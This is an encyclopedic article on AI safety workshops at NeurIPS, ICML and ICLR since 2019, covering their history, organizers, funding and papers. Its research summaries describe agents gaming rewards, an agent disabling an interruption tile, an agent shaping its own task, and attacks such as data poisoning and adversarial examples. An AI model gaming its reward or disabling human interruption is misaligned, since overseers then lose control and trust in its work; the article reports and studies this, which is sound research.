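# AI safety workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019

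## How conference workshops work and what existed before 2019

AI safety workshops are one-day meetings at large machine learning conferences, where researchers present and discuss work on keeping machine learning systems reliable, secure and under human control. The three largest of these conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018), held each December; the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in summer; and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held in spring. All three have hosted workshops on safety or on trustworthy machine learning since 2019. The volunteers who organize the workshops have disagreed about whether to bring together people who study the faults of present systems and people who fear much more capable ones, whether to discuss human extinction openly, and whether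 safety is one subject or many.

### Why the field publishes at conferences

Researchers in most sciences report their results in journals, but computer scientists commonly report theirs at conferences, as Shamir (2010) described in *The Effect of Conference Proceedings on the Scholarly Communication in Computer Science*. They submit a full paper, other researchers review it, and if it passes, they present it in person and the conference publishes it. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, defended the custom in *Communications of the ACM*, partly because he understands a paper's main ideas much better from a talk than from reading it.

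Researchers no longer need a conference to circulate a result, since they can post it on the preprint server arXiv the day they finish it. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio credited arXiv with greatly speeding up the spread of discoveries, though his own group still had a conference deadline about every two months. People keep submitting to conferences for recognition and the company of other researchers. *Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how large the conferences have grown, counted community building among conferences' four core missions and cited workshops as one of the places where it happens. A workshop at NeurIPS can draw its audience from people already attending the conference, which had 13,307 attendees in 2024.

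A conference's main track consists of its fully reviewed papers. ICML 2026 received 26,600 valid main-track submissions, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), and papers at such conferences typically get three to five review scores. NeurIPS allows nine pages of content and hides authors' names from reviewers, according to its main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors respond to the reviews in writing, the reviewers discuss the responses, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommends a decision. For 2026, NeurIPS set a submission deadline of 6 May and promised decisions on 24 September, twenty weeks later. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that ICLR will restrict submissions in 2027 from authors who have never published at a major venue.

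### From proposal to poster session

A workshop begins as a proposal. Each conference appoints workshop chairs for the year, and they publish the rules for proposals. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, asked for three pages on the subject and two on the organizers. Proposers had to list their speakers and mark which had agreed, estimate attendance, name likely reviewers and explain why the workshop was needed now. They also had to show how they would encourage discussion, because the chairs want workshops to be informal places for unfinished work.

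The chairs then recruit reviewers for the proposals. NeurIPS (2026), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops*, reported that 353 of 1,021 invited reviewers took part and that each proposal had at least two reviewers. The chairs decide by consensus rather than by simply adding up scores, and they try to balance research areas. The number of rooms limits how many workshops they can accept, which in 2026 was 102 of 454 valid proposals. Chairs and reviewers may not influence decisions about organizers from their own organization, which for a large company includes every employee worldwide.

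In their advice to proposers, the chairs of ICML 2026, Courtney Paquette and Gergely Neu, gave "AI Safety" as their example of a topic with broad interest that would probably fail to distinguish a proposal from its rivals. They preferred something like "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts", which concerns how to represent a model's uncertainty about data unlike its training data. They added that the first or second edition of a workshop has better odds than a long-running one. The NeurIPS chairs and *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, 2025) treat membership of a series as neither a help nor a hindrance. ICML's preference gives returning organizers a reason to narrow the subject or change the name, so a list of workshop titles may suggest more turnover than there was.

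Once a workshop is accepted, its organizers publish a call for papers, which lists the subjects and kinds of paper they want and the terms of submission. The call for *SafeML2019*, ICLR's 2019 safety workshop, is typical. The organizers asked for extended abstracts of up to four pages, and reviewers could see the authors' names. Submissions were due on 22 February, and authors received decisions on 22 March. Accepted authors presented posters in New Orleans on 6 May, and a few also gave talks.

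People in the field call this review light, although Zamzmi and colleagues ask organizers to find three reviewers for each paper, about as many as a main-track paper gets. But the papers are often shorter, the guidance doesn't require a written exchange between authors and reviewers, and review takes about a month at NeurIPS 2026. Review used to be faster. *First Call for Papers* (2017), for one NIPS workshop, left twelve days between the deadline and the decisions.

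A workshop day lasts seven to nine hours and includes invited talks, short talks chosen from the accepted papers, posters and usually a panel. Organizers may introduce their own workshop and moderate a panel, but they may not give talks. NeurIPS now also forbids them to submit papers to the workshop. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) does not contain this ban. The 2023 chairs and the current ones described the goals of a workshop in nearly the same words, and both complained of proposals with a dozen or more invited speakers, which leave no time for discussion.

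### What non-archival status lets an author do

NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning they do not appear in the proceedings or count as formal publications, so authors can still publish them elsewhere. Organizers may post accepted papers online, and many do, but the papers remain non-archival.

In 2026, someone who submitted a paper to the NeurIPS main track in May may send the same paper to a workshop at the end of August, almost four weeks before the main-track decision. If the main track rejects it, the author may still be able to present it at the workshop in December and use the audience's comments to revise it for the next conference. If the main track accepts it, the paper should be withdrawn from the workshop, since Zamzmi and colleagues do not want work from the main conference to appear there as well. NeurIPS also lets authors submit a paper that has already been presented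 at a non-archival workshop, and tells reviewers who recognize it not to mention the workshop version, so that they don't reveal the authors' names.

An academic who has never worked on safety can try it at a workshop with little effort, since four pages are enough and the paper can still be published elsewhere later. ICLR's chairs also encourage each workshop to open a track for very short papers, partly to reach authors outside the usual publication circuit. Because submitting takes so little effort, readers can't tell from a workshop paper alone whether its author has taken up a new line of research or has sent a paper already under review elsewhere to one more audience.

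### Who pays

NeurIPS promises each accepted workshop one room, a panel table, three microphones, poster boards, live streaming and five full registrations (*NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*). Organizers or their sponsors pay for anything more, such as extra furniture or catering. NeurIPS doesn't cover travel for organizers or speakers. ICML also gives five registrations and no travel money for speakers. ICLR gave only "a couple" of registrations in its first year of workshops, and in its call for proposals (ICLR, 2018) it told organizers to include a funding plan with any sponsorships they had already arranged.

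Organizers supply everything else: the speakers, reviewers, website, schedule and publicity. Most of this work is unpaid. The main expenses are flights and prizes, and the prizes are modest. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), on reverse-engineering what happens inside neural networks, gave three awards worth $1,750 in total.

Outside funders have filled the gap with similarly small sums. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended $3,500 for best-paper awards at ICLR's "Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning" in 2020 and $3,000 for a workshop on security and safety at the same conference a year later. The largest of these grants, $12,545 in June 2025, went to ICML for a workshop on technical AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025).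 Another ICML workshop in 2025 raised $1,500 on Manifund, a platform for small charitable grants. By contrast, Open Philanthropy recommended $166,500, more than thirteen times the governance grant, for FAR AI, a research nonprofit, to support a separate two-day alignment workshop just before NeurIPS 2023. When a workshop is held inside a conference, the host has already paid for the hall and attracted the audience.

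These workshops probably would not have failed without the grants. Neither NeurIPS nor ICML lists funding among its selection criteria. However, ICML does consider confirmed speakers, and speakers are easier to confirm when someone pays for their flights.

### Safety workshops before 2019

The clearest forerunner of the later safety workshops is "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop that ran three times in fourteen months, first at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. In the call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) listed six organizers: himself and Percy Liang of Stanford, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. They wanted papers on robustness to strange inputs and to inputs designed to fool a system, on adaptation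 to a changed environment, and on monitoring, which covers how people can tell that a large system still works and step in when it does not.

The second edition took place at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. Steinhardt, Liang and Weller stayed on, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined them. In the new call, Steinhardt added awareness and value learning. Awareness is a system's ability to recognize when it can no longer make reliable predictions. Value learning covers how a machine could learn what people want when their wishes are complicated, and how it should act while unsure of them. The abstract on the NeurIPS page, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, includes awareness but not value learning.

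Among the sponsors were Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute for research on threats to humanity's survival. CSER later described the event as 29 papers "in AI safety" and praised such workshops for embedding safety in the wider field. Steinhardt had not used the phrase "AI safety" in either call. He wrote about self-driving cars, surgical assistants and reliability engineering, which a machine learning researcher could work on without any interest in existential risk. CSER's count therefore does not show how many contributors thought they were working on AI safety as CSER understood it.

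The third edition was held at ICML in Sydney, which scheduled its workshops for 10 and 11 August (ICML, 2017). According to the abstract in ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the workshop focused on robustness, awareness and adaptation, and again left out value learning.

Four months later, a workshop was devoted almost entirely to alignment. "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" met at NIPS in Long Beach, California, on 9 December 2017. Its organizers were Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan. Three of them had run the Barcelona workshop, but the two workshops were not part of a series. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues began by observing that a learning agent will often "hack" its reward, collecting the points without doing what its designers meant. They set three challenges: learning complex rewards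 that reflect human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with the limited rationality and knowledge of both machines and their users. Reliability was now one part of alignment, and the programme published by NeurIPS covered both. Satinder Singh spoke on avoiding side effects, and Ian Goodfellow applied adversarial robustness, the defence of models against deliberately altered inputs, to aligned AI.

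One day earlier, the same conference hosted another workshop on safety, *Transparent and interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*. Tosi, Vellido and Álvarez were concerned with healthcare, autonomous systems and liability in data-driven industries. They wanted models that doctors and engineers could understand, and they asked how to involve such experts in building them. They used "safety" to refer to settings such as hospitals and roads, where a wrong prediction can injure someone, whereas "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" focused on what the machine itself was trying to achieve.

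Other early workshops covered computer security. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $6,771 to Stanford for a NIPS workshop called "Machine Learning and Computer Security". It classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, as it did its later grants to ICLR. NeurIPS hosted another workshop on machine learning and security in 2018. The *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI*, held the same year, dealt with regulation and wider ethical questions. Its organizers presented it as a complement to a separate proposal on fairness, transparency and accountability, and argued that AI and ethics had enough material for more than two days.

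### Workshops from 2019 to 2026

ICLR had no workshops on a single topic until 2019. Its earlier "workshop track" accepted short papers on any subject after light review, and authors could still publish them elsewhere. For 2019 the organizers invited proposals for single-topic workshops and suggested themes that included interpretability, fairness, transparency and governance. ICLR (2019) later listed ten workshops from that first year, including "Safe Machine Learning" and "Debugging Machine Learning Models". Weller, who had helped organize both 2016 editions of "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", was one of the eight organizers of "Safe Machine Learning". Its call repeats Steinhardt's September 2016 questions about adaptation almost word for word.

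The table lists the main safety-related workshops at the three conferences since 2019. NeurIPS has accepted the workshops listed for 2026, which are due to take place between 11 and 13 December.

| Workshop | Conference | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance | ICLR | 2019 |
| Debugging Machine Learning Models | ICLR | 2019 |
| Security and Privacy of Machine Learning | ICML | 2019 |
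| Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning | ICLR | 2020 |
| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | ICLR | 2021 |
| Socially Responsible Machine Learning | ICML | 2021 |
| Socially Responsible Machine Learning | ICLR | 2022 |
| ML Safety | NeurIPS | 2022 |
| Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning | NeurIPS | 2022 |
| Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models | ICLR | 2023 |
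| Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) | NeurIPS | 2023 |
| Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models | ICLR | 2024 |
| Next Generation of AI Safety | ICML | 2024 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability | ICML | 2024 |
| Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) | NeurIPS | 2024 |
| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS | 2024 |
| Red Teaming GenAI | NeurIPS | 2024 |
| Building Trust in Language Models and Applications | ICLR | 2025 |
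| Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | ICLR | 2025 |
| Technical AI Governance | ICML | 2025 |
| Actionable Interpretability | ICML | 2025 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability | NeurIPS | 2025 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability | ICML | 2026 |
| Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond | NeurIPS | 2026 |
| Foundations of Language Model Security | NeurIPS | 2026 |
| Trustworthy AI for Good | NeurIPS | 2026 |
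| Child Safety in AI | NeurIPS | 2026 |

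## The view that one workshop should join near-term and long-term safety (ICLR 2019)

Near-term safety is work on the faults of present systems, such as a hiring model that discriminates or an image classifier that an attacker can fool. Long-term safety is work on the dangers researchers expect from much more capable systems. ICLR's 2019 workshop "Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance" was the clearest attempt to bring together researchers from both areas. Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) named this as one of the organizers' main goals. Earlier events had mixed the two kinds of research. A Future of Life Institute report on NIPS 2016 noted that "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" also covered long-term problems, and *SafeAI 2019* (2019), a January workshop in Honolulu, aimed to bridge short-term and long-term issues.

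ICLR lists eight organizers. Silvia Chiappa, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and Ray Jiang worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Adrià Garriga-Alonso was at the University of Cambridge, Andrew Trask at the University of Oxford and Christina Heinze-Deml at ETH Zürich. Adrian Weller held posts at Cambridge and at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

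The organizers gave their reasoning in the abstract for *Safe Machine Learning*, the ICLR workshop. Current algorithms are brittle and opaque, reproduce bias, and often pursue objectives that differ from what people want. The organizers expected many of these faults to get worse as systems advanced, since a more capable system can find cleverer ways to exploit a badly written objective. If they were right, someone who repairs a fault today may also be working on an early form of a later danger. Krakovna already chose her research this way. In *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, she described an approach that focuses on problems researchers expect in advanced AI and can already study in current systems.

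### One scheme for both kinds of research

The organizers sorted safety problems into three categories. Specification means defining what a system is for, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does. Their call listed eleven problems.

| Category | Problem | Question for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking | How can designers stop a system from exploiting the gap between the reward they wrote and the one they meant? |
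| Specification | Side effects | How can an agent pursue its goal without needless disruption around it? |
| Specification | Fairness | How can designers keep prejudice in the data out of decisions on hiring, lending or criminal risk? |
| Robustness | Adaptation | How can a system notice that its surroundings have changed, and what should it do then? |
| Robustness | Verification | How can engineers verify useful properties of large systems? |
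| Robustness | Worst-case robustness | Can designers rule out catastrophic failure, or at least put a limit on its probability? |
| Robustness | Safe exploration | Can an agent avoid catastrophes even while it is still learning? |
| Assurance | Interpretability | How can people tell before deployment whether a system works as intended? |
| Assurance | Monitoring | How can people tell whether a large system is performing well? |
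| Assurance | Privacy | How can developers keep a trained model from revealing personal data? |
| Assurance | Interruptibility | How can people keep control of an agent that loses reward when they switch it off? |

In her report Krakovna added a twelfth, preference learning, under specification.

Unfairness and reward hacking can both arise when a model meets its stated objective but misses the intended one. Suppose a bank trains a model to reproduce its past lending decisions. If the bank's staff discriminated, a model that fits the data perfectly will discriminate too. Similarly, a game-playing agent rewarded for points may collect them by driving in circles and never finish the race. The case for grouping privacy with interruptibility is weaker. Both concern what people need to rely on once a system is running, but a method that keeps a model from leaking medical records does nothing to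 keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind published the scheme in September 2018 as the first post on the company's safety research blog. Krakovna's announcement, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, quotes their view that the three areas covered a wide enough range to be useful for sorting research.

DeepMind researchers had used a simpler division a year before. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of test environments on grids, each with a reward that the agent can see and a hidden score for what the designers want. They called a problem one of robustness if the two matched and one of specification if they differed, so interruptibility was a specification problem. In one environment, the agent has to cross a tile that halts it half the time, unless it first takes a detour to press a button that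 disables the tile. Pressing the button earns more reward, but the designers want an agent that doesn't press it.

The 2019 workshop instead placed interruptibility under assurance, as a question of human control. Leike and colleagues had chosen the eight gridworld problems with very powerful AI in mind, and neither fairness nor privacy was among them. The workshop's organizers took categories that grew out of long-term safety and widened them to include fairness and privacy research. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three categories in a brief on AI safety.

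### The people and papers it attracted

About 100 people attended. ICLR lists more than forty reviewers, including Paul Christiano of OpenAI, who worked on alignment, Solon Barocas of Cornell, who worked on fairness, and Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain, who worked on adversarial examples. The organizers relaxed the terms of their first call by moving the deadline to 1 March and accepting papers of up to eight pages. They hid authors' names from the reviewers.

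Each category had one invited talk and one talk chosen from the accepted papers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had helped organize "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in 2017, spoke on how to state the alignment problem formally. Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain spoke on defences against adversarial examples, and Cynthia Rudin argued that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

The papers were much less evenly spread. Of the 35 accepted papers, Krakovna counted 5 on long-term safety and 14 on adversarial examples. The rest were 5 on interpretability, 3 on safe reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward), 3 on other kinds of robustness, 2 on fairness, 2 on verification and 1 on privacy. No title in *Accepted papers* mentions side effects or interruptibility.

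Half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples, as were 14 of the 30 accepted near-term papers. The imbalance therefore came from what researchers submitted rather than from the reviewers' selection. These counts do not show whether the call brought anyone new into long-term safety. They also depend on how Krakovna classified the papers. She counted one on avoiding catastrophes in reinforcement learning as long-term, but three others on safe reinforcement learning as near-term.

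### Two of the long-term papers

In *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues asked when a learning system will change its task instead of getting better at it. Krakovna gave the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could learn the owner's habits, but it could also make the prediction easier by waking the owner early every morning. Many learning algorithms never discover this strategy, because they respond only to their present error. Krueger and colleagues showed that an algorithm can discover it once designers add meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another.

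*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a later version of the paper, describes a simple test. In each round an agent either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its current round's reward, so it should have defected every time, and with a standard learning algorithm it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that cooperated in the previous round have higher scores at selection, so cooperators spread through the population. With this change, the agents often learned to cooperate even though their reward was the same.

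To remedy this, the researchers rotated the agents among copies of the environment, so that a different agent collected the benefit of each sacrifice. This brought cooperation down to nearly its original level, although with ten agents and selection after every round it still occurred up to 20% of the time. They also simulated a news recommender, whose predictions became accurate sooner with population-based training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Rotation did not work well in this simulation. The research suited a joint workshop because Krueger and colleagues connected the same incentive to both filter bubbles on news sites and older fears about advanced AI.

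*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested a remedy for reward hacking proposed by Jessica Taylor, an organizer of the first "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" workshop. Suppose designers have only a rough measure of what they want, called a proxy, and recordings of people doing the task. An agent that maximizes the proxy may do something absurd, while an agent that imitates the people will do only about as well as they did. A quantilizer ranks the recordings by proxy score and imitates only the top fraction, q. If q is 0.1, it chooses at random from the best tenth.

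The method limits the damage because the quantilizer never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the people did. Suppose that true performance is never higher than the proxy score, and that it falls short of the proxy by at most k, on average, in the recordings. Then the quantilizer's shortfall is at most k/q on average:

expected true performance ≥ expected proxy score − k/q

When q is 0.1, the shortfall can be up to ten times k. A smaller q gives a higher proxy score but a weaker guarantee.

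Carey tried this on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a standard reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the standard agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. In the last task, a car that earned reward for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line.

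The quantilizers achieved better true performance than the standard agent on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when q was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and with the car. Krakovna's summary therefore overstates the results by ranking quantilization above both alternatives on every task. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

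The remaining long-term papers were just as varied. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a limit on the losses of an agent that avoids irreversible mistakes by occasionally letting an adviser act for it. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments require AI developers to buy regulatory services from private firms that the governments would oversee.

### The argument for overlap and the warning about solutions

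Chiappa moderated a panel on the overlaps between research areas, with Rudin, Hadfield-Menell, Catherine Olsson and Himabindu Lakkaraju. According to Krakovna, its main conclusion was that better interpretability helps with every safety problem. Someone who can see how a model reaches its decisions can check a loan model for bias or check whether an agent is pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

The panels also connected adversarial examples, the workshop's most popular subject, to alignment. An attacker tries to fool an image classifier by searching for a picture it will get wrong. Similarly, an agent that games its reward has found behaviour that the reward function scores far too highly, so that behaviour can be seen as an adversarial example for the function. On this view, research on making classifiers hard to fool could also help make rewards hard to game.

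The comparison works only if researchers define adversarial examples broadly. Many studied tiny changes to an image, but no tiny change made Carey's robot fall over. In his talk, Goodfellow, an expert on adversarial examples, urged researchers to consider attacks other than small alterations, and a second panel, on research priorities, recommended the same. He also argued for dynamic defences, the subject of his paper *A Research Agenda* (2019). Krueger and colleagues, who came to the same problem through alignment research, later cited that paper for its argument that a defence is badly flawed if it ignores how a model's behaviour changes the inputs it receives.

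But the discussion also raised the concern that, although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, their solutions may not transfer, because a repair that is good enough for a present system may be too narrow to help with alignment. The long-term papers contained small examples of this. Krueger's rotation of agents worked in simple tests but failed in the recommender. Zac Kenton and colleagues found that combining several models helped agents avoid catastrophes in unfamiliar gridworlds. But averaging the models did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a video game with lava and jumps, according to OATML (2019), the Oxford group behind the work. A jump in CoinRun can take about five steps to land, and the researchers suspected that the combined models acted inconsistently from one step to the next. Since a remedy can fail to transfer from a gridworld to a video game,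 it may well fail to transfer from present systems to much more capable ones.

Later evidence supports the organizers' claim that the two communities share problems. Krakovna had classed Carey's paper on reward hacking as long-term safety work, but by 2026 researchers were measuring the same behaviour in leading models. Reward hacking also grew with capability, as the organizers had expected. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that using reinforcement learning to train them to reason raised the rate of reward hacking by 32% to 170%. Common countermeasures applied when the models were in use did not fully eliminate it.

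There is less evidence that the one-day workshop changed what people read or worked on. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Berkeley, sat on the research priorities panel with Goodfellow and Jiang. In his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, he wrote that he had barely touched on interpretability and adversarial examples, mainly because he had not been following those fields. He was only one of about 100 people at the workshop, but the panels had singled out both subjects as useful to alignment.

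### No second edition

"Safe Machine Learning" did not return under that name. The nearest equivalent at ICLR 2020 was a workshop on trust, security and privacy. In 2021, a different group of seven people organized ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*.

ECAI's *SafeML2020* (2020) had a similar name, but four other researchers planned it, for the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Santiago de Compostela. Krakovna and Garriga-Alonso served only on its programme committee, and its call did not mention the ICLR workshop. The final list of 31 workshops published by ECAI (2020) does not include it.

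## The view that safety means trustworthy machine learning

The "Safe Machine Learning" workshop covered fairness, privacy and adversarial examples alongside alignment. Other organizers kept those near-term subjects but left out alignment, or mentioned long-term safety in one line at the end of the call for papers. In their view, a safe system is one that people can rely on today. It withstands attacks, handles unfamiliar data, protects personal information, treats groups of people fairly, and makes decisions that someone can check. Researchers call these properties together trustworthy machine learning.

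### The case for trustworthy machine learning

Researchers can already measure most of these properties. In a paper for ICLR's 2022 workshop *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, Miklós Horváth and colleagues reported an image classifier that correctly classified 80.0% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. For 28.2% of the photographs, they could also certify that no alteration up to a fixed size would change the correct answer. The second figure is low, but other groups can try to raise it, and it will be clear whether they succeed.

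Privacy has an exact definition too. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the chance of any outcome. For a training method M, two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

In differential privacy, the developer chooses the value of ε. When ε is close to zero, someone studying the trained model can learn almost nothing about whether a given person was in the training data. In 2019 nobody had a comparable measure of how far the goals of a much more capable system would stray from its designers' intentions, because no such system existed.

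Academic groups were also working on these properties before anyone proposed the workshops, so an organizer in this field could find speakers and reviewers among colleagues. There were plenty of papers too. ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) lists 33 posters, almost as many as "Safe Machine Learning" accepted across all its subjects.

Researchers don't need a theory of future AI to see the point of work on trustworthy machine learning. The workshop "Debugging Machine Learning Models" took as its starting point models that help decide on jobs, bail, parole and loans (ICLR, 2019). A researcher who thinks talk of superintelligence is nonsense can still agree that a bail model shouldn't make the same mistake about thousands of people.

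In ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020), Nicolas Papernot, Florian Tramèr and three co-organizers gave a deeper reason to group the subjects, suggesting that many of the problems stem from instability. A model can be unstable because its answer changes when someone alters a few pixels. It can also be unstable because it memorizes a single person's record, and so would have come out differently without that record. The idea works well for security and privacy but less well for fairness, which the organizers also included, because a perfectly stable model can discriminate against the same people every time.

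### Three workshops in 2019

Two of the earliest workshops competed for the same audience because both met at ICML in Long Beach on Friday 14 June (ICML, 2019).

The ten organizers of the workshop "Security and Privacy of Machine Learning" included Papernot, Tramèr, Bo Li, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and the cryptographer Dan Boneh. They saw the manipulation and misuse of models as a threat to public safety and users' privacy, so for them safety meant protection from an adversary. The topics ICML lists for the workshop include adversarial examples, stolen models and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training examples. The organizers also hoped for a consensus on how to define an attack, without which two groups can't compare their defences.

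The second workshop, ICML's *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning* (2019), covered failures that can happen without an adversary. The organizers gave the example of a network that reads handwritten digits and confidently names a digit when shown a cat. They wanted models that detect unfamiliar inputs and whose confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right. In their description, they wrote about robustness and reliability in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis but did not use the word "safety".

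ICML (2019) lists five organizers for the workshop, including Thomas Dietterich, who had helped run the first "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", and Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Four of the five organized it again in 2020 (ICML, *Call for Papers*) and 2021 (ICML, *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*). Silvia Chiappa, who had helped organize "Safe Machine Learning", joined them in 2021.

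The debugging workshop, held at ICLR, was the only one of the three whose organizers wrote of "safety challenges". For them, the main challenge was to find systematic mistakes and correct them before a model is deployed. The programme borrowed ideas from software engineering. Daniel Kang won the student prize for a paper on model assertions, which adapt a programmer's checks on running code to a model's outputs. In a talk called "Don't debug your black box, replace it", Cynthia Rudin objected to the whole approach.

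Steinhardt was an organizer here as well, and ICLR lists his affiliations as Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. OpenAI and Google were sponsors. So people with a professional interest in advanced AI helped create workshops that never mentioned it, and people could adopt this framing without dismissing long-term dangers.

### From security to social responsibility, 2020 to 2022

Papernot and Tramèr returned in 2020 with the ICLR workshop on trust, which took place online because of the pandemic. In their call they criticized their own field at length. Most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker make only small changes. Formally, the attacker may replace an input x with any x′ that satisfies

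‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where the left side measures the distance between the two inputs and ε sets the limit. Mathematicians call the set of permitted inputs an Lp ball. The organizers described robustness inside such a ball as a "toy" problem. Researchers had mostly failed to solve it, and even a solution would leave malware detectors and voice assistants far from secure.

The organizers of the 2020 ICLR workshop also took a more political view of what could go wrong. They asked authors to treat a model's owner as a possible adversary, whereas fairness research usually assumes that the owner wants to cooperate. Authors were to look for ways to make a system fairer from the outside, such as changing its inputs. The organizers also welcomed attacks on models that people use unethically, for example to invade privacy.

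A year later, seven organizers put "safety" in the title of their workshop, "Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems", and defined it narrowly. They wrote that security researchers study worst-case attacks, while safety researchers study constraints that a system must satisfy, such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians. ICLR's page describes the workshop as one of the first attempts to bring the two communities together, although "Safe Machine Learning" had covered both kinds of work at ICLR in 2019.

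Security researchers supplied nearly all the papers. Only two of the 50 accepted titles contain the word "safe", and both are on reinforcement learning. Most of the others are about attacks, poisoned data or defences. The runner-up for best paper was *RobustBench*, a standard benchmark for comparing defences against adversarial examples.

Three of the seven, Li, Song and Cihang Xie, helped organize two workshops called "Socially Responsible Machine Learning", at ICML in 2021 and at ICLR in 2022. The aim was models that are "fair, robust, private, transparent, and interpretable", according to ICML's *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning*. The organizers complained that researchers mostly study these properties separately. They also complained, in almost the same words as the 2020 call, about neat mathematical problems that are hard to adapt to real systems. In 2022 they added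 foundation models (large models such as GPT-3 that developers adapt to many tasks), but the topics they listed were still fairness, transparency, interpretability, privacy and robustness.

"Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning" followed at NeurIPS in December 2022. Its organizers proposed to bring together security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning. The list does not include the AI safety community, which Li and the other organizers had invited by name in 2021. The 2022 organizers wanted to reduce social harms. They too presented their workshop as a first attempt, though five of the six had organized the ICLR workshop on social responsibility earlier that year.

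### Bo Li, Dawn Song and their colleagues

The same few people organized most of these workshops. Li and Song both study the security of machine learning, and Li helped organize five of the workshops in four years. The table lists everyone who organized at least three of the security, trust and social responsibility workshops between 2019 and 2022.

| Organizer | Workshops |
|---|---|
| Bo Li | ICML 2019, ICLR 2021, ICML 2021, ICLR 2022, NeurIPS 2022 |
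| Dawn Song | ICML 2019, ICLR 2021, ICML 2021, ICLR 2022 |
| Chaowei Xiao | ICML 2021, ICLR 2022, NeurIPS 2022 |
| Anima Anandkumar | ICML 2021, ICLR 2022, NeurIPS 2022 |
| Cihang Xie | ICLR 2021, ICML 2021, ICLR 2022 |

In 2019, Song also gave a keynote on adversarial machine learning at the rival workshop on uncertainty (Song 2019, *Keynote by Dawn Song*). In 2025 she advised another workshop on trustworthy models. Zico Kolter spoke at the 2019, 2020 and 2021 workshops on security and trust before he became an organizer in 2022.

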